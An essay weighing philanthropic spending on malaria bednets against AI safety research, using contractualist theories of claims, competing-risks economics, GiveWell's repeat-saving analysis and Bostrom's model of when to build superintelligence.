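There are good reasons to doubt that δ grows in proportion to spending. It can't exceed p, so it has to level off eventually. Researchers may achieve nothing until there are enough of them to finish a project, and once the best projects have funding, more money may go to worse ones. If returns shrink this way, $5.5 billion would buy less than the break-even reduction, and perhaps no sum would be enough to reach it.

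The effect of a given effort also depends on how much danger there is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who moves some of an AI lab's computing power from serving customers to safety research. The same sacrifice by customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent (δ = 0.24) if the danger is great, but only from 25 to 14 per cent (δ = 0.11) if it is smaller. Gan presents the figures as a scenario built on judgments about risk rather than as estimates.

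Both results come from roughly halving the hazard, the danger that builds up month by month. Such a cut does little for a recipient if the hazard is small, because there is little to remove, or if it is overwhelming, because the danger that remains will probably kill everyone anyway. For a small proportional cut in the hazard, δ is largest when the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. The commenter on Rethink Priorities' post argued similarly, without the mathematics, that safety work needs a "sweet spot" where things may well go badly but most of the danger is avoidable. The commenter also observed that people who put the risk above 85 per cent tend to be pessimistic about reducing it much.

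Governments are more likely than private donors to have budgets large enough for full dominance. In most versions of the model that Jones (2025) presents in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. How much more a country should spend depends on how effective the spending is. Its effectiveness is also the weakest point in any claim that a large enough safety budget would serve aid recipients better than bed nets.

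Fischer agreed that the commenter had found "the right place to press". He is pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk, so he expects the numbers to favour AMF. He also pointed out that work on extinction risk might sometimes increase the danger, in which case even a mild aversion to risk would favour nets. On the illustrative figures, he is right by a wide margin about a single gift of $5 million, but those figures do not show that he is right about everything donors and governments could spend together.

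### Identified and statistical people

Everything so far relies on measuring claims ex ante, and several of Fischer's readers thought this was the real mistake. One imagined two missiles circling the earth, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will kill 1,000 people in large cities, but we don't know which ones. Because Bob faces certain death and each city-dweller faces only a very small risk, an ex ante contractualist would save Bob, which the reader called absurd.

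Francis makes the same objection with an example in which a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly be killed. The standard ex ante view favours Ted, because no New Yorker faces a risk greater than one in ten thousand. With a large enough population in the lottery, the view would even favour saving Ted's left hand over saving a trillion lives.

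Defenders of the ex ante view know about this problem. Rüger discusses a case from Johann Frick in which we can either rescue Jones, a miner stuck underground, or make the mine safer for 100 others, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety measures would save two lives on average. If there were 1,000 other miners, the measures would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that here his theory "goes too far" and must be supplemented by other principles, such as concern for people's well-being in general. Rüger thinks this makes the theory too flexible to be of much use. Francis objects that the added principle would have to let deaths add up without letting headaches add up to outweigh a death. A principle that did both would make the ex ante view largely unnecessary.

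He keeps ex ante claims but changes the rule for relevance. Whether a claim is relevant depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely, but its weight in the total still depends on the probability. A small risk of death is therefore always relevant to certain death. Francis and Curran disagree directly here, since he sees nothing disrespectful in removing a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death for eight million people instead of saving a hundred others from certain death. For the donor with $5 million, his rule would put billions of 26-minute claims back into the sum. On the illustrative figures, they would outweigh a million claims to 20 days, even though many of the people with the 26-minute claims are old and have fewer years to lose.

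The objection also challenges the case for bednets. Another reader imagined Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends a billion dollars to cure her. Her claim is far stronger than that of anyone who might get a net, since each of them would probably have survived without one. If only the strongest ex ante claim counts, a rich enough donor should apparently pay for Mary's cure instead of funding work on malaria or AI. Fischer replied that contractualism can still help philanthropists choose among the options they are seriously considering. He also granted that effective altruists might have the wrong priorities within global health.

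Overall, Fischer calls the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, so he prefers to consult several and look for actions that most of them support. He includes the ex ante view because he finds it compelling that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even if the group as a whole does worse. This supports Mary's claim better than the girl's, since nobody handing out nets knows which children would have died without them. But Fischer doesn't rest his case for aid on the ex ante view alone. He notes that Curran has defended the same conclusion ex post, by considering the people who would actually die.

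## What happens to the people whom aid would actually save

The 20 days of life that a net gives the girl in the malarial district are an average. The donor's nets would save about 1,000 of the million people they cover, and most of those 1,000 would gain decades. Almost all the others would survive without a net. Safety work may one day protect those others from an AI catastrophe, but it can't help the 1,000, who would die of malaria first without nets.

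### Three outcomes

On the same illustrative figures as before, there is a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens whichever option the donor funds, a just under 10 per cent chance that one happens whichever he funds, and a one-in-a-million chance that one happens only if he does not fund safety work.

The table gives the years of life that three people have left. Each has L years (say 60) if neither malaria nor AI kills her, and T years (say 10) if AI does. The woman would receive a cash grant worth c extra years of life to her and would spend it within a few years.

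| | No catastrophe under either option | Catastrophe under both | Catastrophe only if safety work goes unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Child who soon dies of malaria without a net** | | | |
| Aid | L | T | T |
| Safety work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Child who would survive without a net** | | | |
| Aid | L | T | T |
| Safety work | L | T | L |
| **Woman offered cash** | | | |
| Aid | L + c | T + c | T + c |
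| Safety work | L | T | L |

For the child who would die without a net, aid is better than safety work whether or not a catastrophe comes. The net gives her 60 years if there is no catastrophe and 10 if there is, while the research gives her nothing in either case. No estimate of AI risk can change this, provided that malaria would kill her before AI could. Even if a catastrophe were certain and safety work were certain to prevent it, she would still get ten years from the net and none from the research, so there is no break-even reduction for her. The earlier formula treated the possibility that malaria would kill the girl first as a small correction, but for this child it cancels the whole benefit of safety work. Aid is still better for her if safety work sometimes increases the danger, as Fischer suggested. That would add an outcome in which the catastrophe comes only if the donor funds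 safety work, and there too she lives 60 years with a net and dies at once without one.

For a child who would survive anyway, safety work is never worse than aid and is better in one outcome. This is true of the boy in the next district, and also of nearly every child who would sleep under one of the donor's nets. (If the net spares her a bout of fever, her position is more like the woman's.)

The woman faces a trade-off within her own life. She is better off with the cash unless safety work would have prevented a catastrophe, in which case she loses 50 years of life in exchange for the grant. If the grant is worth an extra month of life to her, she should prefer safety work only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 600.

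Nobody knows yet whether the girl would die of malaria without a net, so her prospects combine both possibilities, and the overlap seemed to include her. The overlap holds for people who might receive aid, but not for those whom aid rescues. An AI catastrophe can kill a child with otherwise fatal malaria only if aid has saved her first, so safety work does not make up even in part for the net she lacked. Safety research can improve the girl's prospects because she may not be that child, but it does her no good if she is.

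### Curran's ex post argument

Whether this should affect the donor's decision depends on whose claims he considers. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, illustrates this with five doses of a medicine that also works as a vaccine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses. Exactly one of five other people will develop the disease, but nobody knows which, and giving each of them one dose would protect them all. Ex ante, when claims depend on each person's risk, Bernard has a claim against almost certain death, while each of the others has a claim against a one-in-five risk of it. Ex post, when claims depend on what would actually happen, "the person who would die if not given the vaccine" has a claim as strong as Bernard's.

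Usually nobody can be sure that anyone will die, so an ex post view needs a way to discount claims. Curran discounts each claim by the difference the intervention makes to the probability of the harm. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows how this works when each person's risk is independent. In his case Guns, forty million Californians each face a one-in-forty-million chance that a gun in the sky will shoot them. The chance that at least one will die is 63 per cent, at least two 26 per cent, and at least three 8 per cent. "The worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, therefore has a claim against death discounted by 37 per cent, and "the second worst-off" has a weaker one.

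The same percentages apply to a $5,000 gift that buys nets for 1,000 children, if each net independently lowers the risk of death by one in a thousand. A $5 million gift buys a million nets, which are practically certain to save somebody and very likely to save at least 900 people. The strongest ex post claim to the nets is then for about 55 years of life, which a child saved by a net can expect to gain after allowing for the danger from AI.

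Claims to safety work do not grow in this way. In Arthur's choice between the ten patients and AI research, the catastrophe would kill either everyone or nobody. Curran therefore counts one hundred million separate claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995 per cent, while the patients' claims need hardly any discount. For a variant in which each citizen's risk is independent, she accepts that 100 citizens will die if Arthur funds the treatment, whereas 50 citizens and the ten patients will die if he funds the research.

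Steuwer's case Gas has the same structure. A gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian. Because all Californians share one fate, the worst-off Californian faces the same risk as any named Californian, and judging ex ante or ex post gives the same result. For the donor with $5 million, the strongest claim to nets rises from 20 days when judged ex ante to 55 years when judged ex post, while the strongest claim to safety work stays at about 26 minutes.

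A donor who compares claims in pairs still buys nets after accounting for the overlap between aid recipients and potential victims of AI catastrophe. Safety work would not benefit the child whom a net would save, so the overlap does not weaken her claim. Most of the other recipients, about 999,000 people, gain nothing from their nets ex post and a little from the research, so they join the billions who have a small claim to safety work.

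Such a comparison could favour safety work in extreme conditions. If there were a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years, a child saved by a net could expect only 10.5 more years, while preventing the catastrophe would give the boy in the next district 55. His claim would be stronger than hers if safety work lowered the danger by more than about 19 percentage points. But the donor would then be helping the boy at the dying child's expense, and could not justify the choice by any benefit to her.

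On a partially aggregative view, the question is whether the many discounted claims are relevant. Curran thinks they are not, because of how Arthur would have to justify his choice to the ten patients. If the citizens' risks were independent, he could tell the patients that about fifty other people would have died had he saved them. If the risk is shared, he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. The same reasoning helps where her ex ante argument was inconclusive. Her sacrifice test did not settle the case of nets, because a net lowers any one child's risk by so little, but ex post the donor has to justify the choice to about 1,000 people who would actually die.

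The argument implies that a danger weighs less because it would kill everyone at once. Steuwer holds that a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die too, which suggests treating Guns and Gas alike, since each kills one person on average. He argues that an ex post view that discounts claims can't do this without adding up tiny claims, as if the football viewers could outweigh Jones in the Transmitter Room. Curran accepts the difference, on the view that an average matters only so far as it tracks what we expect to happen. That explains why Arthur cannot promise to save fifty people, but the implication is still awkward.

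### Judging relevance before discounting

Curran's result depends on discounting the claims before asking which are relevant. The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk pointed out to her that one could ask about relevance first. A death from AI is as bad as a death from disease, so all the citizens' claims would count, and one would then add them up and discount them. Arthur would have to weigh the equivalent of fifty deaths against ten, and would fund the research. On the bednet figures, 8,000 deaths from AI would outweigh 1,000 from malaria. The result would be the same even if the two groups had no members in common.

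Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island where one person lives. The route saves a great many passengers time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. Surely the airline may use it. But if one judges which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability, the passengers' claims to convenience are irrelevant beside the islander's claim to avoid death, and the route would be wrong however small the risk. Curran concludes that Kowalczyk's order would make ex post views far too averse to risk.

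This is a good objection to the rule as it stands, but Francis can keep small risks of death relevant without requiring us to ground the planes. Before asking whether a claim makes weaker ones irrelevant, he discounts it for the improbability of the harm. The islander's claim is then too weak to exclude the passengers' convenience, while billions of small claims against death from AI still count alongside a child's claim against death from malaria. Francis developed this rule for an ex ante view, but it seems an ex post theorist could use it too.

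Steuwer objects to any rule of this kind. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance that puts a bystander at a tiny risk of death. If that risk is always relevant to a death, it breaks the tie, and we must save the person who does not need the ambulance. Steuwer finds this implausible. But this result seems a smaller problem than banning the flight path, so Curran's reply to Kowalczyk does not settle whether a partially aggregative donor may count the billions.

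### Deciding as if with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that if you would rightly rank two options in the same order whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them in that order now. They extend this rule to ties. If full information might lead you to prefer one option but could never lead you to prefer the other, you should choose the first.

Suppose each person in the table has a guardian who cares only about her. The guardian of the child who would die without a net would choose aid in every outcome, so the basic rule favours aid. With full information, the guardian of the child who would survive anyway might prefer safety work but would never prefer aid, so the extended rule favours safety work. The woman's guardian would choose cash in two outcomes and safety work in the third, so the rule gives no answer.

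The rule doesn't settle the donor's choice either, because he has to consider everybody, and full information would sometimes favour nets and sometimes safety work. If a catastrophe will come regardless, he should still buy nets, because ten more years of life are better than nothing. But if safety work would prevent the catastrophe, he should fund it even when comparing one person with another, because the boy's 50 years outweigh the dying child's ten. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are, so a one-in-a-million possibility is enough to stop it from applying.

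The exception is a donor who always puts the worst-off person first, however much others lose. A child who dies at three is worse off than one who dies at thirteen, so this donor would buy nets in all three outcomes, and the rule would settle his choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority.

### The child nobody can name

A defender of safety work can reply that nobody, including the parents, knows which child a net would save, so each parent in the district can only weigh their own child's prospects. At $5 million, they would all ask for nets. But if many donors together could improve each child's prospects more through safety work than through nets, every parent who thought only of their own child would ask for safety work. The donors would not seem to wrong anyone by agreeing.

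Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distrust this kind of agreement. They imagine that Teresa, the stranger with two medicines for two boys who are going blind, knows that one medicine would favour Adam and leave Bill badly impaired. The boys' guardians both approve of it because they think each boy has an even chance of doing well. Teresa could not justify the medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's approval, because that approval rests on ignorance. Even if she did not know which boy would lose, she would know that a fully informed guardian for one of them would object. The donors similarly know that about one parent in a thousand would object if the facts were known. This weakens the appeal to unanimity but is not a case for nets, because many more parents would prefer safety work if they knew the facts.

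The defender also has to choose between naming the children and describing one of them as "the child whom a net would save". The defender can't accept a policy as better for everyone just because it comes out that way under some description of the people. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that this reading would turn the ex ante Pareto principle into a version of utilitarianism, which would not help someone who refuses to add up claims.

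Steuwer thinks it doesn't matter whether a victim can be named. He imagines a president explaining a deadly policy to its victim. The president might address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" that makes the policy fatal. Both descriptions refer to one particular person, even if the president doesn't know who it is. But if a random process will pick the victim later, "the Californian who is going to die" does not yet refer to anyone in particular. Steuwer calls a victim whose fate is already fixed "doomed" and one whom chance picks later "luckless". He gives the doomed person a full claim against death, named or not, and the luckless person a claim only against the risk she faced.

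He supports the distinction with a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half could have stayed behind, and each pilot's chance of survival would have risen to one in two. The base rejected the plan. Better prospects for every pilot do not seem to justify dooming half of them. Steuwer finds the plan no better if all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes have too little fuel to return. He would also object if sabotage had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders merely declined to call them back, which is closer to the position of a donor who fails to buy nets.

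The parents' agreement counts for more when the victims are luckless. There is no hidden fact about their children that the parents could learn, so their approval does not rest on the kind of ignorance that troubled Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. Steuwer would let the donors act on their agreement.

An ex post view makes the donors' choice of safety work harder to justify. Whether the victims are doomed or luckless, it is practically certain that nets on this scale would save some child, who is as real as any child we could name. If the donors choose safety work, she dies and gains nothing from it. Francis objects that nobody has this strong claim before chance picks her, because every child in the district faces a risk of about one in a thousand and none faces certain death. He adds that the strength of one child's claim should not depend on whether other children run the same risk.

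Steuwer makes a similar point with the example of a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a finger but expose each to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is 63 per cent for the whole state, but just over 1 per cent for Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. An ex post view might therefore forbid the state to release the chemical while allowing every county to do so. The strength of an ex post claim to aid also depends, oddly, on the size of the donation. Nets for ten children cost $50 and have about a 1 per cent chance of saving anyone, so the strongest ex post claim to them is worth about 200 days of life. If 100,000 such donors pool their money, the strongest claim is worth 55 years, although no child's risk has changed.

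These objections count against giving a strong claim to a child when chance has not yet determined whether she will die. They don't apply to a child whose weak immunity already means she will die without aid, and malaria probably has victims of both kinds.

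## The view that lives should be counted, with the overlap as a correction

A donor willing to add up small gains across people can avoid most of these puzzles. He estimates how many deaths each option would prevent on average, or how many years of life it would add, counting a year the same whoever gains it. He then picks the option with the larger number.

On the illustrative figures, $5 million of nets would prevent about 1,000 early deaths and $5 million of research about 8,000. The gap is smaller when measured in years of life, because nets mostly save small children while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. A child saved by a net can expect to live another 55 years, so the nets add about 1,000 × 55 = 55,000 years. If a catastrophe ten years from now would take 30 years of life from the average person alive today, the research adds about 8,000 × 30 = 240,000 years.

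| | Nets | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths prevented, on average | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Years of life added, on average | 55,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost per death prevented | $5,000 | $625 |
| Cost per year added | $91 | $21 |

Safety work prevents eight times as many deaths per dollar as nets and adds a little over four times as many years of life. This result doesn't count future generations, and it holds even if safety work is no better for the girl or any other recipient. But it depends heavily on the assumption that $5 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which works out to $50 billion per percentage point. Safety work would still prevent more deaths per dollar than nets if a percentage point cost anything less than $400 billion, and would add more years if it cost less than about $220 billion.

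For the girl herself, safety work matches a net only if it cuts the risk by 0.0011. To match the nets in total years, it needs to cut the risk by only about one in 4.4 million, a reduction nearly 5,000 times smaller.

Someone who counts lives doesn't need the overlap to reach this conclusion. If the million recipients were immune to an AI catastrophe, the research would lose the 50 years it gives them in total, out of 240,000. The nets would gain 5,000 years, because every child they saved would live out her full 60. Safety work would still be far ahead. The overlap is therefore a correction, which mostly makes aid worth a little less. The correction grows if catastrophe is likely and close. With a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years, the nets would add only 10,500 years and the research about 280,000.

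### Two dangers competing for one life

Survival dependence applies to safety work as well. A child benefits from AI safety research only if she survives malaria, just as she gets the full benefit of a bed net only if she survives any AI catastrophe. Economists call such dangers competing risks, because a person dies of whichever comes first.

Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, argue that because people can die only once, they have little reason to guard against one danger if another will probably kill them sooner. A vaccine against the nearer danger therefore gives them more reason to protect themselves from the rest. Data from a large international vaccination programme supported this, and the effect came from people's behaviour rather than from biology. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities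 under Competing Risks*, conclude that judging a programme only by deaths from its target disease may significantly underestimate its benefits.

Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts the argument where people know when each danger would strike. If malaria would kill a child at four and AI at twelve, preventing the AI catastrophe alone gives her nothing. The result differs when the timing is a matter of chance. If each danger carries a constant yearly risk, her life expectancy is one divided by the sum of those risks. For example, if she faces a yearly risk of 1 per cent from malaria, 1 per cent from AI and 2 per cent from everything else, she can expect 25 more years. Removing either malaria or AI alone adds about 8 years and removing both adds 25, so each measure helps on its own but adds more when the other is also taken. Chang also finds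 that people don't always respond to one kind of protection by buying more of another, so the wider benefits that Dow and colleagues describe may not appear.

The bonus for doing both is large in this example because each measure removes an entire danger. On the donor's figures it almost vanishes. The extra that a recipient gains from having both the net and the research is the product of the two cuts in risk and the 50 years that a catastrophe would take:

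0.001 × 0.000001 × 50 years, or about a second and a half.

Across a million recipients, that comes to 18 days of life. Even if the research removed the whole 10 per cent danger, each net would be worth 22 days instead of 20. The bonus is also the same whichever option one treats as first, so it favours neither. Changes in behaviour will hardly add to it, since no family will look after a child differently because her risk from AI has fallen by one in a million.

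Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, similarly find that people would pay less to avoid a particular danger when they also face others, substantially less if the other dangers are large and negligibly less if they are small. Here the 10 per cent danger from AI reduces the value of a net by 8 per cent, while the malaria deaths that nets could prevent reduce the research's benefit to the recipients by only about 0.1 per cent.

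### Saving the same children twice

Charities face a version of this problem within aid, and GiveWell tried to measure it in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024). The report covers mosquito nets, preventive malaria medicine and vitamin A, which charities give to the same young children repeatedly. GiveWell had assumed that each round saved different children and returned them to a normal life expectancy. Its researchers worried that the programmes might be saving the same frail children every time.

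In one worked example, a million children receive malaria medicine every year until they are five. GiveWell had assumed that malaria would otherwise kill 0.5 per cent of them a year, and that the medicine would halve this. On those assumptions, the medicine saves 2,500 lives a year, or 12,500 over five years. But if it saved the same 2,500 children every year, the true total would be 2,500, which is 80 per cent lower.

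GiveWell thinks the real error is much smaller, for two reasons. First, most malaria deaths come early. GiveWell's revised estimate of the risk is 1.13 per cent in the first year and 0.10 per cent in the fifth, so much of the benefit arrives before a programme could save anyone twice. Second, the children in most danger change somewhat from year to year, partly because outbreaks occur in different places.

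Nobody can observe which children the medicine saved, so GiveWell looked at children leaving hospital after a severe illness. It cites Kwambai and colleagues (2023), who found that 9.3 per cent of Kenyan under-fives treated for severe anaemia died within a year of going home, about thirty times the usual rate. GiveWell's best guess is that 20 per cent of the children saved in one year were also saved the year before. This lowers the five-year total to about 11,100, which is 11 per cent below the original estimate. If the share were 40 per cent, the total would be 22 per cent below it. GiveWell admits that children leaving hospital may be a poor guide, because some will have gained immunity and others will have lasting damage.

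This correction is about the same size as the one for a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. Applying both to the donor's nets lowers their total from 60,000 years to about 49,000, which changes the comparison with 240,000 only a little.

GiveWell also has ethical concerns about such corrections. If it discounted a child's life for every danger she would still face, saving a child in Sweden would count for more than saving one in Burkina Faso, which would penalise the poor child twice. A discount for AI catastrophe is less troubling because the catastrophe would kill the Swedish child too.

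Another of Chang's results is that cutting a risk by a given proportion adds most to life expectancy when that risk is the deadliest. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent a year, twice the malaria risk that GiveWell originally assumed for these children, so on these figures AI would be the greater threat to them. But the donor can't cut both risks by the same proportion. Malaria medicine halves the malaria risk for each child it reaches, while the $5 million of research reduces the risk from AI by one part in 100,000.

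### What a country should pay

Economists have used the same method to work out how much a whole society should spend on AI safety. Jones imagines a typical American who cares only about his own life and divides his income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk from AI that arrives in about ten years. This person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it does no more for him than another dollar of consumption.

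Jones makes a quick estimate by multiplying three numbers. The first is how much the risk falls as spending rises, and he assumes that 1 per cent more spending lowers it by 0.01 per cent. The second is the risk, which he puts at 1 per cent. The third is the value of a life, for which American agencies use about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, suggests spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

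In the full model, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

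The 15.8 per cent looks too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending that share for ten years would cost a typical American about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, and lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000. Jones seems to have measured the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods. With both in years, the 1 per cent risk he assumed would justify no spending on his baseline assumptions about what money can achieve, but a 5 per cent risk would still justify roughly 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

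Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that a benevolent planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove the danger completely, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. This figure is the value of complete success and does not show how much safety a given sum would buy.

Both calculations assume the money would otherwise be spent on consumption, so neither compares safety work with aid. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than $10 million. But the $10 million is what Americans would be willing to pay to prevent a death, whereas safety work costs $625 per death prevented on the donor's figures.

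A later extension of Jones's model adds aid. People divide their income between consumption, foreign aid and AI safety, and existing aid budgets indicate how much they care about strangers. Safety work protects those strangers too, so a country that pays to save them from disease should, to be consistent, pay to save them from AI. This raises the lower bound from 1.8 to about 4 per cent of GDP, although the doubt about Jones's units affects both figures. Aid is then evidence for spending more on safety, and the extra money comes out of consumption. The model is less useful to a donor who has already decided to give away much of what she has. Her own consumption hardly affects her choice, which leaves only the rule that she should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

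Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package of measures shows how different the results of these two tests can be. Cutting the risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 181,500 Americans on average, at a cost of at most $2.2 million each. That is well below $7 million, the lowest value of a life that they take from American agencies. If everyone in the world is counted, the same cut would prevent at least five million deaths, at up to $80,000 each. The package is therefore well worth its cost by the standards of American regulation, but the same money would prevent up to sixteen times as many deaths if it could all be spent on nets at $5,000 a life. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of half a percentage point is more likely, which would lower the package's cost per death prevented to $16,000.

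But most of that money would go towards preventing pandemics. They allow up to $10 billion for AI, which alone would match the nets if it made a catastrophe that kills five billion people 0.04 percentage points less likely.

### What the donor can say to the girl's parents

People who refuse to add up different people's claims will object that nobody gains 240,000 years. Each person gains a few minutes. The girl's parents could accept a loss that brought their daughter something better or spared another child something worse, but it is harder to see why they should accept one because the total gain to others is larger.

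A reply can draw on Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996). They begin with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that strangers will send money for one little girl's operation but hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals will let slightly more patients die. They partly explain this by the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for money, so she may give up nearly all of it for a small chance of a cure.

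A rational player of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, although each change removes a one-in-six chance of death. This is because with three bullets left he still has an even chance of dying, and money is worth less to him if he dies. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that this explanation assumes people can't buy annuities and life insurance. Where the explanation holds, the amount people in great danger would pay for safety overstates how much society should spend on them.

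Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew how much danger they would face. If everyone were equally wealthy, they would want each dollar to go wherever it removed the most risk, whether it paid for one patient's operation or for a guardrail that spared each of a million pedestrians a one-in-a-million risk. On the donor's figures, someone who knew only that she was one of eight billion people would expect to gain about 4 minutes of life from the nets and 16 from the research. The donor can tell the girl's parents that they would have chosen the research if they hadn't known where their daughter would be born.

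But people do know who they are, and they never made any such agreement. Those who didn't know would treat everyone's gains as possible gains of their own, and the separateness of persons is a reason not to. Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, believed that people choosing in such ignorance would give priority to the worst off rather than maximise the total. With this reply, a donor who already counts lives has something to say to each person, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the girl's claim should come first.

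Counting lives doesn't oblige the donor to choose whichever gift saves the most lives on average, either. The nets are practically certain to save hundreds of children, while the research has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor could value every life equally and still prefer to be nearly sure of saving some. That caution is easier to defend for one gift than for a whole movement's giving, because 10,000 gifts of $5 million would, at the same rate, lower the risk by one percentage point.

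Differences in wealth cause more trouble for the reply. Pratt and Zeckhauser's rule that each dollar should remove as much risk as possible holds only among people who are equally rich. They assume that wealth makes being alive more valuable, and conclude that people who didn't yet know their own wealth would agree to spend more on protecting rich lives than poor ones. This would strengthen the case for safety work, which protects the rich along with everyone else, but few donors to either cause would want to use that argument. A donor who counts the girl's life as equal to a rich person's has to defend that on other grounds, because self-interested people in the thought experiment wouldn't choose it.

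## What the poor stand to gain from AI, and what they would choose

The calculations so far include only the chance that AI might kill the girl in the malarial district. AI might also cure her diseases and lengthen her life, in which case safety work that slowed AI would delay those benefits for her. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these possibilities to ask when people now alive should want superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human. He concludes that the poor generally have reason to want it sooner than the rich do.

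### A risky operation

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying during it, but the disease will kill her later. About 170,000 people already die every day, mostly from illness and old age.

In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. Superintelligence would bring medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which works out at a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching it now would kill everyone with probability x. The launch raises expected lifespan if

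(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

This result generously assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, that everyone receives the medicine, and that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her thirtieth. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 per cent. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the model to endorse a 97 per cent risk. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it leaves out the distribution of the gains and the possibility that people value each extra year less than the last.

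In his fuller models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, and falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now. If extra years have diminishing value as well, which makes people more averse to the gamble, the best wait is about 13 months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the same four waits are 9.4, 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years, so in these examples the starting risk affects the wait more than risk aversion does.

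### Why the poor might want AI sooner

Bostrom argues that the best time to launch AI differs from person to person. Old and sick people may not survive a long wait. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if AI kills everyone and more to gain if it brings abundance. So, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off should therefore accept a shorter wait than someone who weighs everybody's interests equally.

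One might object that poor countries have young populations, who can wait longer. Bostrom replies that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it. That may be true on average, but bednets mostly protect small children. The girl has about 60 years left if she doesn't die of malaria, which is more than the average person alive has. The table applies Bostrom's simple formulas to her and two other people. The last column assumes that AI would give each of them 1,400 years if it didn't kill them, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

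| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 20 extra years | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (an old or sick person) | 99.3% | 67% | 8.9 percentage points |
| 40 (the average person) | 97.1% | 33% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 60 (the girl) | 95.7% | 25% | 1.4 percentage points |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the person with ten years left should not wait, while the girl should wait about four years. The formula assumes the same chance of dying every year, but a child who survives her first few years has a much lower chance of dying for decades, so she could wait longer still. Poor people would therefore choose different waiting times, and those whom nets protect would choose some of the longest.

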